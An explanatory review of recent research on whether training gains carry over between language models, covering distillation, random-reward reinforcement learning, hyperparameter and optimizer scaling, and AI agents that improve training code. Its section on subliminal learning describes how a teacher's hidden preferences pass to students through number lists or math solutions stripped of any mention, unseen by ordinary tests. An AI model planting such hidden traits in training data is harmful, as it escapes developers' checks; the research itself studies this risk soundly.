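Several studies from autumn 2026 report student models that outperform their teachers, usually by a small margin and with a modified training method. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), an 8-billion-weight student averaged 76.1 per cent over six tests, compared with 73.8 for its 30-billion-weight teacher. With ordinary on-policy distillation, the same student averaged only about 65.7. The teacher's total size is misleading, since it uses only about 3 billion of its weights for any one token, fewer than the student does.

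*Dr. OPD* (2026) reports that a 1.7-billion-weight student scored higher on average in mathematics than its 4-billion-weight teacher, again only with a modified method. In *A Stronger Teacher Within* (2026), the teacher was a strengthened form of the student's own model. The student scored 36.2 to the teacher's 35.3 in mathematics in one case and 59.3 to 57.2 in another.

A student can surpass its teacher because training doesn't have to be pure imitation. The developer can discard the teacher's wrong solutions, as DeepSeek did. If the student is already better than the teacher at some problems, it could also keep those strengths while adding the teacher's. In the examples so far, students have beaten their teachers by one or two points in mathematics or code, where answers are easy to check. These examples don't show that a chain of students could keep improving this way without new problems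 or new rewards.

### Traits that pass through number sequences

A model trained on another's outputs can also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach it. In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait of the teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, studied this mostly with Pythia-160M, a small language model. They trained a teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one chosen animal, for example "dog". The teacher then continued lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't a properly formatted list, trained new students on 10,000 of the remaining lists, and measured the probability the students gave to "dog" in new sentences about favorite animals. Control students trained on number lists from the original model, which had no special preference.

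They repeated the experiment thousands of times with different training settings and different pairs of models.

| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
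| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

The medians include only successful runs, which Tang and colleagues defined as those where the student gave the animal a higher probability than the highest-scoring control student did. With different starting weights and data order, about 81 of every 100 runs failed this test, and in half of the other 19 the probability rose by less than 0.8 points. The typical rise across all 100 is therefore probably even smaller. For identical models, only 3 runs in 100 failed, so 35.3 points is close to the normal result.

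The selection is reasonable for testing whether any transfer happens between different models. When the models had different starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, while chance alone would produce more than 586 such runs only 5 per cent of the time. The effect is therefore real but usually tiny, although the largest rise was 61.1 points.

Researchers had doubted that such transfer was possible. According to Tang and colleagues, earlier theoretical work showed that training a student on a teacher's outputs can pull the student toward the teacher when both started from the same weights. Experiments found no transfer between models that had started from different weights. These results suggested that transfer might require shared starting weights.

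Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, still held this view in August 2026. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The student's shift toward the teacher's favorite animal became 1.9 times as large in a Gemma model and 1.3 times in a Llama model. They concluded that the number lists carry accidental quirks of the teacher network, which only a student with the same quirks can pick up. If so, the teacher and student must start from the same weights.

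But their teachers and students always came from the same model, so they didn't test that last step. Tang and colleagues tested it and found that a shared start helps greatly but isn't necessary. Part of the explanation may be that the signal is simpler than quirks specific to one network. When they replaced the teacher's lists with random ones that kept only how often each number appeared, 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between identical Pythia models remained, compared with only 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models.

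A trait can be present in the data even when it fails to transfer. In Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, training on a teacher's number lists barely changed the preferences of two Llama models, yet the researchers could work out from the lists which animal the teacher's instructions had favored. The same lists did have an effect when the researchers trained the students differently, for instance by adjusting only the table that represents tokens. Earlier failures to transfer traits between different models may therefore be partly due to how the students were trained.

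Traits pass more easily between different models in on-policy distillation. Tang and colleagues found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from separate families, with the loss limited to tokens in both vocabularies. The teacher's probabilities help explain this, because they can show that it considers "bear" unusually likely even if the text never mentions bears. When they used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M.

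The trait a student acquires may also differ from its teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) found that a teacher instructed to prefer emerald could raise a student's probability for green more than for emerald. In about three quarters of 900 tests, another trait gained more than the teacher's. In every pair, the teacher and student started from the same checkpoint.

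Ordinary solutions matter more than the number lists to a developer who distills mathematics from an older model into a newer one. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that preferences also passed to students through worked answers to GSM8K problems, with every mention of those preferences removed. The students' mathematics scores stayed within a point of the control students' scores, so a mathematics test alone wouldn't have revealed that the preferences had transferred.

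### What outputs leave behind and what they cost

Unlike a task vector, which contains every change made in fine-tuning, including changes nobody knows about, a million algebra solutions show very little of what the teacher learned about chemistry. A developer who wants to pass on a broad improvement therefore needs questions that cover all of it. The teacher's mistakes are also harder to remove when no program can check its answers.

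Writing the solutions takes much less compute than learning to find them. DeepSeek spent about 5,000 GPU hours creating its training data, or $10,000 at the GPU price it assumed, and 101,000 hours on the reinforcement learning that produced R1-Zero. The collection contains about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student went through it two or three times. DeepSeek trained all six students on the same text, which could also be used for later models, but each new student needs its own training run.

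If the developer saved the solutions that the teacher wrote during its own reinforcement learning, students can train on those, and the teacher doesn't have to write new ones. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) tested this with 4-billion-weight teachers. Students trained on carefully chosen old solutions scored only 0.4 points lower in mathematics than students trained on new ones, and 0.9 points higher in coding. In mathematics, this spared the teacher from writing 96,000 new solutions, or about 58 million tokens.

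However, an older model's solutions may become less useful for training as base models improve. If a new model already solves a problem more often than the older one did, training it to imitate the older model could make it worse. The developer can leave out such problems, but as more are excluded, the new model can learn less from the older one. Further progress then depends on finding new improvements, and DeepSeek concluded that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

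## Experiments that repeat a method on a different model family

A developer can also rerun the training method on the second model, which avoids any mismatch between the two models' weights. But the method may have worked only because of something particular to the first model.

Researchers have used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, for the most thorough tests of whether improvements carry over between model families. Many of these researchers used only Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which are good at mathematics and free to download. Experiments in 2025 showed that one of these models improves under almost any reward, including rewards assigned at random.

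### Training on random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and kept the other settings the same. The model generated 16 solutions to each problem, and each solution received a reward of 1 or 0. Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500. The table gives the gains after 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain in percentage points |
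|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct rewards.

They then repeated the experiment on other Qwen2.5 models and models from the Llama and OLMo families, ten models in all. The two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with every reward except the random one. The random and incorrect rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo and sometimes made them worse. The OLMo models improved substantially only with correct rewards.

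Shao and colleagues tested two published training methods on several model families. One rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers, and the other trains it on a single example. Both improved Qwen models as much as rewarding correct answers did, but they often failed to improve models from other families. The test was a little unfair to the single-example method, because it used the same example for every model, and the method's developers had suggested that different models may need different examples.

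### How a coin toss can change a model

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each solution with the others the model wrote for the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a coin toss decides the rewards instead, every solution has an expected advantage of zero, so the increases and decreases in probability should cancel out on average.

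Shao and colleagues suggest that they don't quite cancel because of clipping, a limit in GRPO. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20 per cent since the model wrote the solutions, the algorithm stops pushing it up. A token with a probability of 0.02 reaches this limit at 0.024. A token with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never applies. Over many steps, this makes the model's most common behaviour even more common.

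Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers to mathematics questions, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output. Of the answers with code, 60.9 per cent were right, compared with 28.0 per cent of those that used only words. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90 per cent. The Llama models never wrote code, so training had no such behaviour to strengthen. One fine-tuned OLMo model wrote code in 98 per cent of its answers, but only 21 per cent of those were right, compared with 40 per cent of its answers without code.

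Even two Qwen models of the same size needed opposite changes. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B does worse at mathematics with code than without it, and about 94 per cent of its gain came from problems where it switched from code to words. Good rewards improved both models, but a developer who had concluded from the other model that more code improves mathematics would have harmed Qwen2.5-7B.

The evidence for the clipping explanation is weaker than the evidence about code. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably. But two of their three ways of removing it also cut the number of weight updates to an eighth, and with the third, some runs still reached high scores by chance. They left the mechanism open in the first version of their paper, then made clipping central to the abstract of a February 2026 revision.

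Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that clipping explains the gains from random rewards. They derive a limit on how much clipping can contribute and conclude that it provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes a model more certain of its answers, which doesn't by itself make the answers better. They also report gains from random rewards in Meta's Llama and Alibaba's QwQ, so the effect may not be limited to Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

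### Memorized questions and low starting scores

Qwen's training data may also have included the test questions. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 question. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 per cent of the questions word for word and answered 53.6 per cent correctly. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8 per cent and answered 2.4 per cent correctly. On a newer test, LiveMathBench, the Qwen model completed none of the questions and answered 2 per cent correctly.

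Wu and colleagues then used a program to generate long arithmetic expressions that no model could have memorized. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these expressions, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged it. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME competitions are consistent with this. Random and incorrect rewards each added 10.2 points on the 2024 competition. On the 2025 competition, held after the models' release, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. However, each competition has only 30 questions.

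In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorized answers inside the network. They copied activations from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B into the original, layer by layer. Activations from layers up to the 20th restored the correct answers, but the effect dropped sharply at layer 21. The same procedure recovered hardly any answers in Llama. They could also raise or lower Qwen's scores on the suspect tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons.

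This is good evidence that training changed something specific in Qwen, but weaker evidence that it made the model recall answers. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That would include questions the model solved because it now wrote code more often.

Part of the gain may be due to a starting score that was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers on reinforcement learning with the models' official results and found that most had understated how good the models were before training. Better prompts, suitable settings and more careful reading of the answers could have produced much of the improvement without changing any weights.

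Shao and colleagues' own data support this. When they put meaningless Latin placeholder text in front of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4 to 68.8 per cent without any training, which is nearly the whole gain from random rewards. Compared with that higher score, correct rewards still add about 10 points and random rewards only about 2.

### Narrow and broad practice

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (August 2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the effect of random rewards also depends on the practice questions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied requests from chatbot users. Training on the mathematics problems reproduced the surprising gain, while training on the varied requests barely changed the score on one mathematics test and lowered it on another.

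They then repeated this with a fine-tuned version of OLMo 3. With 10,000 varied questions, its scores in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions all collapsed after about 400 steps. With 100 mathematics questions, its score in mathematics (GSM8K) fell from 86 to about 32 per cent, while the other two scores fell by only 2 or 3 points.

Clay and colleagues think narrow practice makes a model more certain of the answers it already favors in that subject. This helps if those answers are mostly good, as with Qwen. But OLMo 3 started with 86 per cent of its GSM8K answers right and still got much worse, so a high starting score can't be enough. The two sets of questions differ in size as well as variety. A model sees each question far more often in a set of 100 than in a set of 10,000, and this repetition may matter more than the subject.

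### Two learners with the same answers and rewards

All these comparisons share a weakness. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each model writes its own practice solutions, so two models that get the same reward rule still learn from different text. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removed this difference.

Mao and colleagues used two checkpoints of OLMo-2 7B. The earlier one was from the end of general pre-training, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the later one had trained on another 5 billion tokens from a more carefully chosen mixture. Each checkpoint produced a set of solutions to newly generated arithmetic word problems, and Mao and colleagues assigned the rewards at random. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same solutions and rewards, in 16 paired runs of 500 updates per set.

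| Who wrote the solutions | Who learned from them | Score before training | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier checkpoint | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Later checkpoint | Later checkpoint | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. This counts against Chen and colleagues' proposal that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong solutions that could earn a reward by luck. Both learners here had the same number of wrong solutions rewarded by luck. The problems were also new, so the model can't have memorized their answers.

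The gains varied widely between runs. With the earlier checkpoint's solutions, one run took the later checkpoint from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent. That run accounts for nearly all of the 4.5-point average gain, and the other 15 runs gained an average of only about 0.4 points. The result for the later checkpoint's solutions depends less on a single run, because the average gain is still almost 12 points without the best one.

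Mao and colleagues also trained checkpoints in the ordinary way, each on its own solutions. Across 12 checkpoints from the later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three. This may be why Shao and colleagues found no benefit for OLMo-2. If the same model can gain a lot at one checkpoint and lose at another, testing one checkpoint can't show whether a method suits the model's family.

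Correct rewards gave a much clearer pattern. A checkpoint from early in pre-training gained 0.4 points, while one from the end of pre-training started at 2.5 and gained 79.5. Two other checkpoints started at 3.5 per cent, but one reached 8.5 in its best run and the other 55. A model's score before training is therefore a poor predictor of how much a method will improve it.

### Correct rewards in several families

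With correct rewards, reinforcement learning has helped every major family in these experiments. Shao and colleagues found gains in Qwen, OLMo and Llama, and Mao and colleagues found them in OLMo-2, OLMo-3 and the small SmolLM2. Reinforcement learning also worked on small Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models in the distillation study mentioned earlier. The basic method therefore carries over, although the size of the gain varies.

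*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the effect of mistakes in the rewards by replacing a share of the correct answers with wrong ones that the model often gave. With up to 30 per cent of the answers wrong, most combinations of model and subject did nearly as well as with clean data. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even at 70 per cent, whereas Llama got worse from 50 per cent. On graph problems, Qwen also got worse from 50 per cent. Qwen's robustness therefore seems to come from what it learned about particular subjects, so a developer can't count on it in other subjects.

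A method with correct rewards can still fail if the model never produces anything to reward. Clay and colleagues showed this with an artificial task in which a model earned a reward only for writing a particular film quotation. Before training, Qwen2-7B wrote it 3.5 per cent of the time, and training raised this to 99.9 per cent. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5 per cent and reached only 10 per cent. The larger and newer Qwen3-8B never wrote the quotation, so it had no rewards to learn from.

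The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of success in one attempt. With 16 attempts, it is 44 per cent for Qwen2-7B and 7 per cent for Qwen3-1.7B. If p is zero, more attempts don't help. A small difference between two base models can therefore decide whether the same method works very well or not at all.

More detailed rewards can sometimes fix this. On one AIME problem, a Qwen2.5 model rewarded only for the right final answer rose from 3.9 to 10.2 per cent. When Clay and colleagues also gave it partial credit for five intermediate steps, it reached 92.2 per cent. They wrote the list of steps for that one problem, so the result shows what is possible with an unusually good checker, which most problems don't have.

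Sometimes a method adds little because earlier training has already given the model the same improvement. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen models that had already been through Alibaba's own reinforcement learning, even correct rewards barely improved them. If two of Anthropic's compute multipliers overlapped in this way, their combined gain would be less than the product of their separate gains.

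Testing a method on several model families takes a lot of computing. Each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, or 192 GPU hours. Five rewards on ten models come to roughly 9,600 GPU hours, and repeating each run eight times to average out luck would take about 77,000. An AI system that searches for better training methods and scores its ideas on a single base model could easily pick one that depends on a quirk of that model. Checking for this on other models would take much more computing.

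### Prompts and agent designs

A scaffold is easy to copy to another model, but the effect of its instructions depends on the model. Shao and colleagues made eight models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" and measured the effect on their MATH-500 scores.

| Model | Usual prompt | Python prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 64.4 |
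| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.8 | 15.2 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, fine-tuned | 21.4 | 18.6 |

The same sentence helps three models and harms five. It only steers them toward a way of working that some of them are good at, and contains no information about mathematics.

The Latin placeholder text is a more extreme case. Qwen2.5-Math-7B performed better with it than with any of the four sensible prompts Shao and colleagues tried, so an automatic search for the best prompt would have chosen it, but there is little reason to expect it to help a different model.

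A scaffold that relies on good tools and tests is likely to suit more models than one that relies on carefully worded instructions. None of the models in the table could run the code they wrote. A working Python interpreter in the scaffold would have done the calculations correctly for any model, and might have helped even one that is bad at predicting a program's output. The model would still have to write correct code and use the interpreter when it was needed.

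The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers from the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI presented in 2025, is a coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own scaffold. A scaffold it developed with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet also improved the programming scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini. Several of the changes gave the agent better ways to view and edit files, which would help almost any model that writes code.

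The design could still suit Claude 3.5 Sonnet best. The other models also did better with it than with the original scaffold, so some of the gain carried over, but a separate search with o3-mini might have found a scaffold that suits o3-mini better. Instructions can also become outdated. If a scaffold makes an older model check every calculation twice, a newer model that rarely miscalculates wastes time on the extra checks. A developer may therefore have to test and rewrite parts of a copied scaffold to get the full benefit.

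## Experiments that repeat a small-model discovery at larger scale

A method can also fail to carry over because the second model is much larger than the first. Training cost is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens, and developers usually increase both together. A model with a hundredth of the weights, trained on a hundredth of the text, costs about a ten-thousandth as much. A developer could run 700 experiments on models that small for 7 per cent of the cost of one full-size run, but this saves money only if the gains hold in large models.

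### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Even a single setting, such as the learning rate, may not carry over to a larger network. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that the best learning rate for simple image classifiers changed by roughly a factor of ten as the layers widened from 256 to 8,192 neurons. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest.

The reason is visible in one neuron that adds up n inputs:

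h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Before training, the weights are random and about half are negative, so the terms largely cancel. The changes from a training step don't cancel. If δ is the slope of the loss with respect to h, the slope for weight i is δxᵢ. Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW builds, divides each slope by its usual size, so in the first step every weight moves by the learning rate η, in whichever direction lowers the loss:

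change in wᵢ = −η × sign(δxᵢ)

change in h = −η × sign(δ) × (|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₙ|)

Every term now pushes h the same way, so the change in h is proportional to n. If the inputs have an average size of 1 and η is 0.001, one step moves h by 0.256 in a layer with 256 inputs, but by 4.096 in a layer with 4,096. If h is normally about 1, the second step overwhelms it. To keep the change at 0.256, the learning rate has to fall as the width rises:

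new learning rate = 0.001 × 256 / 4,096 = 0.0000625

This rule applies only to tables of weights whose number of inputs grows with the model's width. However wide the model is, it looks up one token at a time in the token table, so that table's learning rate should stay the same. If a developer lowered the rate for the whole network, the hidden layers would be stable but the token table would hardly learn.

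*Tensor Programs V* derives rules of this kind for every part of a network, including the size of the starting weights. With its method, μTransfer, a developer builds the large model according to these rules, searches for good settings on a narrow version and copies them across. In one translation test, where the narrow version had a quarter of the full width, μTransfer gave a median score of 35.33, compared with 35.00 for a search on the full-size model using the same total computing. When the researchers copied settings without the rules, training broke down.

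The largest test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights. The researchers searched for settings on a model with 40 million weights, and the search cost 7 per cent as much as the final training run. The final model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a model trained with GPT-3's original settings. However, the model with the original settings also used a different form of attention, by mistake, and less precise arithmetic, so the better settings may not explain the whole difference.

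The method has limits. It doesn't cover settings that prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. The best size for the starting weights also changed with the number of layers. And good settings for one dataset or task may be wrong for another.

*Tensor Programs V* points out something odd about μTransfer's success. The narrow model has to be wide enough for its best settings to match those of the large model, yet the large model still has to learn something the narrow one doesn't, or nobody would train it. The best settings evidently stop changing at a much smaller width than the learned function does, and the paper doesn't explain why. This gap makes research on small models useful, because developers can reuse a small model's settings in a large model that learns a different function.

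### Whether faster optimizers stay faster

The optimizer Muon came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, contestants set 77 records in less than two years and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Muon produced the third record. Developers later used it to train much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and, in a modified form, Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights.

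That Kimi K2's developers chose Muon doesn't show how much they gained from it. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, measured the gain at several sizes. They compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, using models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights, and defined the speed-up as

speed-up = tokens AdamW needs ÷ tokens the other optimizer needs, for the same loss

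Earlier papers had claimed that other optimizers trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that many of these comparisons used a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied setup with a 100-million-weight model, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training up to twice as fast. No optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speed-up from the best ones, including Muon and the related optimizer SOAP, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion weights. At that size, the advantage no longer showed in ordinary tests, where the AdamW model averaged 67.15 per cent over ten question sets and the Muon model 66.98. A curve fitted to 16 training runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights.

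Three months later, Qiu, Chen and colleagues replied in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) that such gains shrink because the settings are wrong for the larger models. They tuned each optimizer carefully at 190 million weights and calculated the settings for larger models from theory. For a square table of weights, AdamW's learning rate should be inversely proportional to the width, as in the single neuron, but Muon's should stay the same. Weight decay should be inversely proportional to the width for both. With these rules, Muon and SOAP remained about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion weights. When they scaled Muon's settings by the rule that suits AdamW, Muon was less than 1.1 times as fast as AdamW at that size.

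Small mistakes in the settings matter this much because loss falls very slowly as computing increases. If loss is proportional to computing raised to the power −0.05, then

relative change in computing ≈ relative change in loss ÷ 0.05

so a loss 2 per cent too high looks like a 40 per cent waste of computing. That is as large as the whole advantage the researchers were trying to measure.

Qiu and colleagues show that scaling the settings badly can make a real gain disappear, but not that this happened in Wen and colleagues' experiments. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula to the best settings at smaller sizes and used it to predict the settings at 1.2 billion weights, rather than simply reusing those of the small models. A full search at that size confirmed the prediction for AdamW. The same check for Muon would have helped to establish whether bad scaling affected their results.

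Larger experiments have since favored the newer optimizers. In the NVIDIA study *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models on trillions of tokens. One model had 8 billion weights, and another had 72 billion, of which 8 billion are active for any one token. Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. This doesn't strictly contradict the curve fitted by Wen and colleagues, which assumed about 20 training tokens per weight. Even one trillion tokens for 8 billion weights is 125 per weight, and Wen and colleagues had found that the advantage grows with more text. Very large batches, up to 100 million tokens per step, also hurt AdamW more than Muon or SOAP.

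At this scale, though, the standard version of SOAP became unstable with large batches because part of its calculation relied on outdated gradients, so Khona and colleagues had to update that part at every step. An idea can therefore work at large scale even if the code that implemented it on small models fails.

Developers still have to choose new settings as models grow. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (November 2026) lists the best learning rates found for the main weight matrices at three model sizes.

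| Optimizer | 124 million weights | 350 million | 760 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.0019 | 0.00106 | 0.00085 |
| Muon | 0.0192 | 0.0109 | 0.00876 |
| SOAP | 0.00186 | 0.00332 | 0.00199 |

As the models grow, AdamW's best learning rate falls by more than half, roughly as the theory of width would suggest. Muon's falls just as much, although under that theory width alone shouldn't change it. SOAP's rises and then falls. Differences in depth, training length or the implementation of each optimizer could all contribute.

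### Improvements that are worth more in large models

Some improvements help more at larger scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They swapped individual components of a small transformer for older ones and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of these swaps less than doubled the computing needed.

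The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate factors gives 21.7, but the modern transformer needed only 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modeling before transformers. Anthropic's compute multipliers may overlap too.

A factor of 7.9 is a long way from 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from improvements whose value depends on the amount of computing. They trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's loss falls more steeply. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove follows these two curves, where C is the computing used:

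LSTM: a × C^(−α)

transformer: b × C^(−β), with β larger than α

If an LSTM uses computing C, the transformer can reach the same loss with less, and the saving is

C ÷ (computing the transformer needs) = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

For example, if α/β is 0.8, a thousandfold increase in computing multiplies the transformer's advantage by 1,000^0.2, or about 4. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9 at one loss and 29 at a lower loss. Extrapolating the curves to the computing budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of 352, even for a transformer without the later refinements.

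The other improvement of this kind is Chinchilla scaling, which means increasing a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. Developers had previously made their models too large for the amount of text, a mistake that wastes more computation as budgets grow. Correcting it gives a 3.7-fold gain at 2023 budgets. All the improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain, and these two account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale, where a factor of 100 counts twice as much as a factor of 10.

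These numbers are much less certain than the measurements on small models. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the curves must be extrapolated over several orders of magnitude to reach the amounts of compute used in 2023. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs at large scale, so better settings might narrow the gap. The total of 3,360 leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come partly from better training data. But the two main improvements still accounted for most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the slopes by 25 per cent in either direction.

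If they are right, a developer who relies on small experiments may adopt a change that stops helping in large models, or reject one that would have become valuable. For example, an architecture that is slightly worse than the transformer at 10 million weights but improves faster with more computing would fail a test on small models alone. Developers can train each candidate at several sizes and compare how fast it improves, but this takes more computing, and the disagreement about Muon shows that the measured rates depend on how well the researchers tuned each size.

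Dependence on scale also limits what a sudden burst of new ideas could achieve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. Even much better algorithms would then have little effect until developers had built up enough computing power.

The choice of baseline can create the appearance of progress when nobody has discovered anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency seems to improve by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with the budget, but it doesn't improve when compared with the previous year's transformer.

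### AI agents that make training code faster

AI agents now search for training improvements, and some of what they find carries over easily because it changes only the speed of the calculation. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each version, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. Bouchard, in *Your AI Can Improve Itself*, reports that AlphaEvolve made a kernel used in training Gemini, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, 23 per cent faster. AlphaEvolve also recovers about 0.7 per cent of Google's computing capacity worldwide.

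A faster kernel saves time only while it is running. If it takes up a share p of the training time, then

share of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 0.19 × p

If p is 5 per cent, for instance, the whole run becomes a little under 1 per cent shorter, which saves millions of dollars on a run costing hundreds of millions.

A model trained with the new kernel learns exactly what it would have learned with the old one, provided the two kernels give the same results. An engineer can check this by comparing their outputs, without training a model, and can then use the new kernel in any network that performs the same operation. The 23 per cent speedup may not carry over, because a kernel that suits one chip and one size of table may be slower than the original with a different chip or table size. Measuring this takes minutes.

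Some changes make training faster but also alter what the model learns. nanochat, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's small open-source project for training chat models, switched most of its calculations to eight-bit numbers. Its *Leaderboard* records that each training step became slightly less useful but much quicker, for a net saving of about 4 per cent. Whether the switch is worthwhile in another model depends on how well that model tolerates rounding errors, which has to be tested with a training run.

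In the NanoGPT speedrun, four of the 77 records up to March 2026 are credited to an AI agent along with a person. Two came from faster kernels or better use of the chips' memory. Another agent discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a problem human contestants had missed for months. METR judges that none of the four contained a deep new idea, but that they look much like recent human entries. Nobody published how many failed attempts preceded these records or how much computing they took.

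### AI agents that change how a model learns

Karpathy's experiment is one of the clearest tests of whether an agent's discoveries hold in a larger model. In early 2026 he gave a coding agent a program that trains a small language model. The agent repeatedly changed the program, trained a model briefly, and kept the change only if the result improved. The published version, autoresearch, uses one GPU, one file of code and one measure of success. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training.

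The agent searched for changes on a 12-layer model. Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer model, and the time needed to match GPT-2 on a collection of 22 tests fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Doubling the number of layers makes a model about eight times as large if its width grows in proportion.

The gain is too large to be luck. Karpathy had trained the previous version seven times with identical settings, and its scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. Matching GPT-2 takes 0.2565. Five runs with the agent's changes averaged 0.269, above the best of the seven, even though they trained on less text. The new version used 8.7 tokens per weight, down from 9.5. If the number of weights stayed the same, it trained on about 8 per cent fewer tokens, so most of the time saved came from learning more from each token and the rest from faster steps.

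Karpathy tested the 20 changes together on the larger model, so some may have no effect there, or even do harm that the others outweigh. With 700 attempts, a few changes could also have passed the small-model test by chance.

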